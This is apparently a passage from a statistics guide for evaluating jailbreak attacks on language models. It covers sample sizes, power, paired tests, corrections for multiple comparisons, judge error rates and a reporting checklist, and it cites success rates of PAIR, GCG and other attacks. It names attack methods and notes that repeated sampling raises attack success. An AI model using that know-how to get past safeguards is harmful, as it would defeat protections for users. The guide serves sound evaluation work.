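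An evaluator who wants the average ASR over settings can draw one setting at random for each behavior and use the responses saved to test more behaviors. With 1,000 behaviors and an average ASR of 16%, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. This takes 1,000 responses, compared with 3,600 for running 36 settings on 100 behaviors. But each setting would be tested on only about 28 behaviors, too few to identify the best setting. To find it, she can screen all the settings on a small part of the list and run the two or three most promising ones on the rest. Only Union Coverage requires every setting on every behavior, and the control requires the same number of responses again.

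## State what a result of this size supports

The earlier calculations help someone plan a benchmark, but a reader of a finished paper has to take the number of behaviors as given and decide which of the paper's claims it can support. Chao and colleagues (2024) ran four attacks on the same 100 behaviors, which makes their results good practice for this. The target models are long out of date, so the success rates are only of historical interest.

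| Target | PAIR | GCG | JB-Chat | Prompt with RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 69% | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| Llama-2 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 47% | 0% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 4% | 0% | 78% |

JB-Chat is a ready-made prompt template from a public website. The other three attacks are familiar from the sections on cost.

### Three comparisons on 100 behaviors

Out of 100 behaviors, PAIR succeeded against GPT-4 on 34 and Prompt with RS on 78. If we treat these as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the 44-point gap is about 32 to 56. The difference also holds if we pair the results by behavior. In the least favorable case, only Prompt with RS succeeded on 66 behaviors and only PAIR on 22, and McNemar's test still gives a p-value below 0.0001. So 100 behaviors were plenty for this comparison. But Prompt with RS used about 1,000 queries per behavior and PAIR used 51, so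 the result doesn't show which attack is stronger with an equal number of queries.

GCG's 80% success rate against Vicuna looks better than PAIR's 69%, but the unpaired p-value is about 0.07 and the interval for the difference runs from −1 to 23 points. In a paired test, the gap is significant as long as PAIR succeeded on no more than seven behaviors where GCG failed. Chao and colleagues' stored verdicts would give that count.

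PAIR never succeeded on Llama-2, so we can compare it with GCG without looking up the result for each behavior. The two attacks differ only on the three behaviors that GCG broke. All three favor GCG, which gives an exact p-value of 0.25. GCG's true success rate could be several times PAIR's, or the two rates could be the same.

### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

The interval for the gap between GCG and PAIR against Vicuna includes zero, but it also includes a 20-point advantage for GCG, which most people would care about. The result therefore doesn't show that the two attacks are equally strong against Vicuna.

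To claim that two attacks are equally strong, an evaluator first has to decide how large a gap she would still call equal, and the whole confidence interval for the gap has to fit within that range. Suppose she chooses ±5 points, both true success rates are 50%, and she wants an 80% chance of supporting the claim. She needs about 2,100 behaviors per attack in an unpaired design, or about 840 in a paired design where the two attacks have different outcomes on 20% of behaviors. With 100 behaviors, the paired design's margin of error would be almost ±9 points, so she couldn't make the claim even if the observed gap were zero.

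*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which concerns audits of content moderation, recommends that auditors distinguish a finding, no finding and an uninformative result, and that they set the boundaries between these before extracting any data. The same labels would suit comparisons of attacks. For the developer who cares about differences of 10 points or more, an interval that excludes zero is a finding. An interval that includes zero but excludes gaps of 10 points is no finding, and she can treat the attacks as interchangeable. An interval that includes both zero and 10 points, like the one for Vicuna, is uninformative.

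With a very long list, the opposite mistake is to treat a difference as important because it is statistically significant. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that even a tiny difference can be significant in a large sample. With 10,000 behaviors, if the paired outcomes differ on 20% of them, a paired test will usually detect a gap of 1.3 points. That gap is a finding, but it is too small to give the developer a reason to act.

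### Small studies exaggerate the gaps they detect

In the earlier example, two attacks have true success rates of 50% and 55%. If an evaluator runs each attack on its own 100 behaviors, the observed gap must be at least 14 points to be significant, and the chance of that is only about 11%. Any significant result in favor of the better attack will therefore show an advantage at least 2.8 times the true 5 points. About 1 in 30 significant results will favor the weaker attack.

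The table shows how this changes with the number of behaviors. The true gap is 5 points throughout.

| Behaviors per attack | Power | Smallest significant gap | Average significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 19.6 points | 24 points |
| 100 | 11% | 13.8 points | 17 points |
| 400 | 29% | 6.9 points | 9 points |
| 520 | 37% | 6.1 points | 8 points |
| 1,560 | 80% | 3.5 points | 5.6 points |

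The exaggeration arises when people publish or remember only the significant results. The evaluator's measurement is unbiased, so the average gap would be 5 points if every group published its result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, warns that published findings on attacks and defenses may reflect selective reporting, and that neither academic attack papers nor companies' safety reports are an unbiased census. The bias can run in either direction, because a group that has invented an attack benefits from a high ASR, while a company releasing a model benefits from a low one.

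*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls an overestimated effect a Type M (magnitude) error and an effect in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. It recommends estimating the risk of both when designing a study. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to language research. In its example, 65% of people prefer system B to system A. A survey of 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time and overestimates it only slightly when it does. A survey of 25 people detects it about 30% of the time, and at least 18 of the 25 (72%) have to prefer B for the result to be significant.

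"With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility" estimates a minimum detectable difference of 1.62 points for MRPC, a 1,725-item test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Papers that claimed a new record on MRPC reported an average gain of 0.63 points. A significant gain on MRPC is therefore likely to be an overestimate, even though the set has more than three times as many items as AdvBench.

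These calculations need a value for the true gap, which nobody knows. Card and colleagues advise against using the observed gap instead. For GCG and PAIR on Vicuna, it gives a power of about 44%, but this only restates the p-value of 0.07. The typical size of earlier improvements in the same field is a better source. Daniel Lakens, in the blog post *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), notes that Gelman himself has since said he wouldn't use the calculations in practice and values them mainly as rhetoric. That seems a reasonable view of the table above. The table gives good reason to distrust a surprising 15-point gain from a short list, but dividing a published gap by three doesn't give a valid estimate of the true gap.

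### Rankings involve many comparisons

A leaderboard with nine models contains 36 pairs, and some gaps will look significant by chance. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) tested which gaps in one such ranking stay significant after correcting for all 36 comparisons, using the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions in this version. The correction was Holm's method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by 36, the next by 35, and so on. If an adjusted value would be lower than the one before it, it is raised to match.

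Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant after the correction. They were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points wide, and all had an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Tested alone with the ordinary unpaired formula, each would have had a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.03 and been called significant. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so he couldn't pair the results by question. A paired test would probably be more powerful, so some of these gaps may be real.

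The same correction changes which Vicuna results are significant. The four attacks make six pairs, and without a correction, three of the six gaps are significant in an unpaired test: PAIR is behind JB-Chat and Prompt with RS, and GCG is behind JB-Chat. Holm's method raises the p-value for GCG's gap from 0.048 to 0.19, so only PAIR's two deficits remain significant. None of the three gaps between neighbors in the ranking is significant, even without the correction. The 100 behaviors therefore support the claim that PAIR did worse than the two best attacks on this model, but not a ranking of all four.

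Claims about models in general also depend on a second sample size, the number of models tested. *EvalSafetyGap* includes an audit of ten models, and its interval for the correlation between capability and ASR includes both negative and positive values. With ten models, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 or below about −0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. Testing each model on more behaviors would make the ten ASRs more precise but wouldn't increase the number of models.

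### Judge errors become more convincing as the list grows

A short calculation shows why a longer list doesn't correct judge error. Let $p$ be the true ASR. The judge's true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it records as successes. Its false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly records as successes. Among $n$ behaviors there are $np$ real successes, of which the judge records $\mathrm{TPR} \cdot np$, and it adds $\mathrm{FPR} \cdot n(1-p)$ false ones. Dividing by $n$ gives

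$$\text{observed ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot p + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p).$$

The number of behaviors cancels out. Chao and colleagues measured both error rates for six judges on 300 hand-labeled examples. With those rates, a true ASR of 30% would produce the following results:

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Observed ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 39.1% | 9.0% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 90.9% | 10.0% | 34% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 89.1% | 13.2% | 36% |
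| Llama-3-70B | 94.5% | 11.6% | 36% |
| HarmBench classifier | 87.3% | 26.8% | 45% |
| Rule-based | 90.9% | 64.2% | 72% |

These error rates apply only to the kind of responses in the 300 examples. If Llama-3-70B wrongly flagged 11.6% of all failed attempts, PAIR's 100 failures against Llama-2 would have had about a 4 in a million chance of producing an ASR of 0%, as they did. The judge must make far fewer mistakes on Llama-2's responses than it did on the hand-labeled set. Its error rates seem to differ between sets of responses, and that can give two equally safe models different ASRs.

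Suppose two models both have a true ASR of 30%, and the judge catches 94.5% of real successes on each. It wrongly flags 5% of the first model's safe responses and 15% of the second's, perhaps because the second model discusses the request at length before declining. The expected measured ASRs are 31.9% and 38.9%, and the 7-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

| Behaviors per model | p-value if the observed gap is 7 points | Chance of a significant false gap |
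|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 18% |
| 400 | 0.04 | 55% |
| 520 | 0.02 | 66% |
| 2,000 | 0.000004 | over 99% |

An evaluator with 100 behaviors would probably report no significant difference, which is correct. Using 2,000 behaviors would almost certainly lead her to conclude, wrongly, that the first model is safer.

The false gap is larger for safer models, because it equals the difference in false-positive rates times $1-p$. At a true ASR of 1%, the same judge would produce a gap of almost 10 points.

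Judge errors also reduce statistical power when the error rates are the same for both models, because they shrink the measured gap. With a true positive rate of 94.5% and a false positive rate of 11.6%, success rates of 50% and 60% are measured as 53% and 61%. An unpaired test then needs about 555 behaviors per attack instead of 385.

### Measure the judge on each model and attack

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues derive the same equation in *Comparison requires valid measurement* and show that checking a judge's overall accuracy is not enough. In their example, two systems each have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. It still gives them average ASRs of 46% and 60%, because it mostly misses real successes on the first and mostly counts failed attacks as successes on the second. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and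 each attack.

With both error rates in hand, an evaluator can solve the equation for the true ASR:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For the second model in the example, this is (38.9 − 15)/(94.5 − 15), or 30%. But the error rates are also estimates with sampling error. Chao and colleagues' FPR of 11.6% comes from 22 false alarms among 190 harmless examples, so its Wilson interval runs from about 8% to 17%.

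Suppose an evaluator estimates an FPR of 15% from 100 hand-labeled safe responses and knows the TPR exactly. The corrected ASR has a margin of about ±13.5 points with 100 behaviors and ±6.7 points with 2,000. Most of the remaining margin comes from the small number of labels, so adding more behaviors could never bring it below ±6. Labeling another 300 responses would reduce it to about ±4.1. Past a certain benchmark size, labeling more responses is a better use of the budget than adding behaviors.

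### An audit with 6,642 human labels

Judges can do much worse than in Chao and colleagues' test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits four automated judges on responses from four open models under five attacks, using 100 HarmBench behaviors. A separate judge, a version of StrongREJECT's, first selected responses it considered harmful. Human labelers then rated 6,642 of them and found only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing.

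This is consistent with the agreement of about 90% that Chao and colleagues found. The audit left out responses that the first judge had considered safe, including most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The remaining cases were hard, so the four judges' accuracy across a whole run would be higher. Because the audit left out responses the first judge considered safe, it also can't show how many harmful responses that judge missed. Its 22% also depends on the mix of attacks, one of which can make up to 10,000 tries per behavior and so has many chances to trigger a false alarm.

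The consequences for rankings are still serious. For one small model, the audit multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. This moved Best-of-N, which tries many variants of a prompt, from the highest ASR to the lowest. If Best-of-N stops at the first flagged response, the judge may have flagged that response by mistake, so the paper sensibly recommends collecting several flagged responses per behavior. Averaging the verdicts of several judges helped little, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

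It also proposes a reduced list of 41 behaviors that are easier to judge, on which average accuracy rises to 70%. Cutting the list from 100 to 41 widens the margin of error at an ASR of 50% from about ±10 to ±15 points. The shorter list can still be the better choice when judge error is the larger problem, but it no longer represents the subtler harms.

### The same responses, scored from 42% to 100%

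*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, shows how repeated tries affect a weak judge. The study collected 100 responses from Llama-2 to each of 50 AdvBench requests, without using any attack. It counted a request as a success if the judge accepted at least one response, or the one response that a scoring model picked.

Keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave an ASR of 100%. A trained classifier gave 80%, and the language model Qwen3, following StrongREJECT's grading instructions, gave 50%. One of the researchers read the responses and estimated about 42%, though the paper calls this an informal observation. With a single response per request, all three automated judges had given 0%.

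Part of the rise is real, since repeated requests do sometimes get a harmful answer, but accumulated false alarms can also explain some of it. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless responses about 63% of the time.

The choice of judge also changed how attacks ranked in the study's main experiment. Across 50 requests to each of three models, a translation-based attack had the most successes by keyword matching (144 of 150) and the fewest by Qwen3's verdicts (4). In 31 of 50 responses that the researchers read, the model had only translated the request back into English. They describe the differences they found as observations and don't claim statistical significance, because they ran the full experiment once and never validated the Qwen3 judge in this setting. More papers with 50 behaviors should describe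 their results this cautiously.

### Success rates that measure different things

Two ASRs can be incomparable even when the judge is perfect. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for comparing them. The true quantities behind the ASRs must be worth comparing, and each ASR must validly measure its quantity.

A 2023 result by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues fails the first condition, and adding more behaviors would not make its comparison fair. They reported an ASR of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG on a version of Llama-2. They could pick the best of 392 responses to each request for their method, but had only one for GCG. If each response has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

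Chouldechova and colleagues then tried repetition alone on another published set, with 160 requests. Taking the best of 50 responses to each unaltered request gave an ASR of 83% on a small Llama-2 model. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88%, with about 50 tries. The judges weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of that jailbreak's success came from the number of tries. A new attack should therefore have to beat plain repetition with the same number of responses.

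The same 160 requests illustrate a failure of the second condition. One of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without harming anyone. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be fine in two. The original study reported an ASR above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence of weak safeguards. Adding a thousand more requests of this kind would give a very precise measure of the models' willingness to discuss politics, but it would not show whether their safeguards are weak.

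### What papers and system cards leave out

Readers often can't check a claim because a basic number is missing. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 claims about compressed models and could not assess five. For four of those, the source lacked the sample size, the baseline or any usable numbers, sometimes because the evidence existed only as an image of a chart. Such claims may still be true. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in jailbreak papers, which often define attack success rate (ASR) ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code.

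The system cards that companies publish with new models matter even more, because regulators have begun to use such evaluations as their main empirical evidence, as Kaur notes. A percentage in a card is hard to interpret without the number of prompts. The 0.22% failure rate mentioned earlier for Claude Opus 4.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.06% to 0.8% if it came from 900 independent prompts, and from about 0.18% to 0.27% if it came from 50,000. The date and version matter too, since *EvalSafetyGap* points out that a company can change a model's weights, system prompt or filters without changing the product's name.

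An interval is also easy to misread if its source doesn't say which kinds of variation it covers. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, is a good model. It explains that its intervals reflect variation across its core scenarios but don't cover repeated responses or all possible misuse requests. It adds that a significant difference between two systems doesn't show whether training, architecture or company policy caused it.

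### A reporting checklist

A report of a jailbreak result should include:

- the number of behaviors, their source, the rule for selecting them and the number of families of near-duplicates
- the number of successes and what counts as one, with the number of responses per behavior
- each attack's search budget and stopping rule, and the ASR of the unaltered requests with the same number of responses
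- a 95% interval and the kinds of variation it covers
- for a comparison, the smallest gap that would matter, the observed gap with its interval, and the number of split outcomes in each direction
- every attack, setting and model that the researchers tried, and their correction for multiple comparisons
- the judge's version and its two error rates for each model and attack, with the number of human labels behind them
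- the model's version, the test date, the system prompt and the sampling temperature
- a file with the verdict for each behavior

An unsound sentence about the Vicuna result would be: "GCG is a stronger attack than PAIR, with a success rate 11 points higher."

A sound statement of such a result would be: "A 2024 test compared GCG and PAIR against Vicuna on the 100 behaviors in JBB-Behaviors, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. GCG succeeded on 80 behaviors with 256,000 queries per behavior, and PAIR succeeded on 69 with an average of 34. The unpaired 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to 23 percentage points, so these totals don't establish which attack would succeed more often on similar requests."
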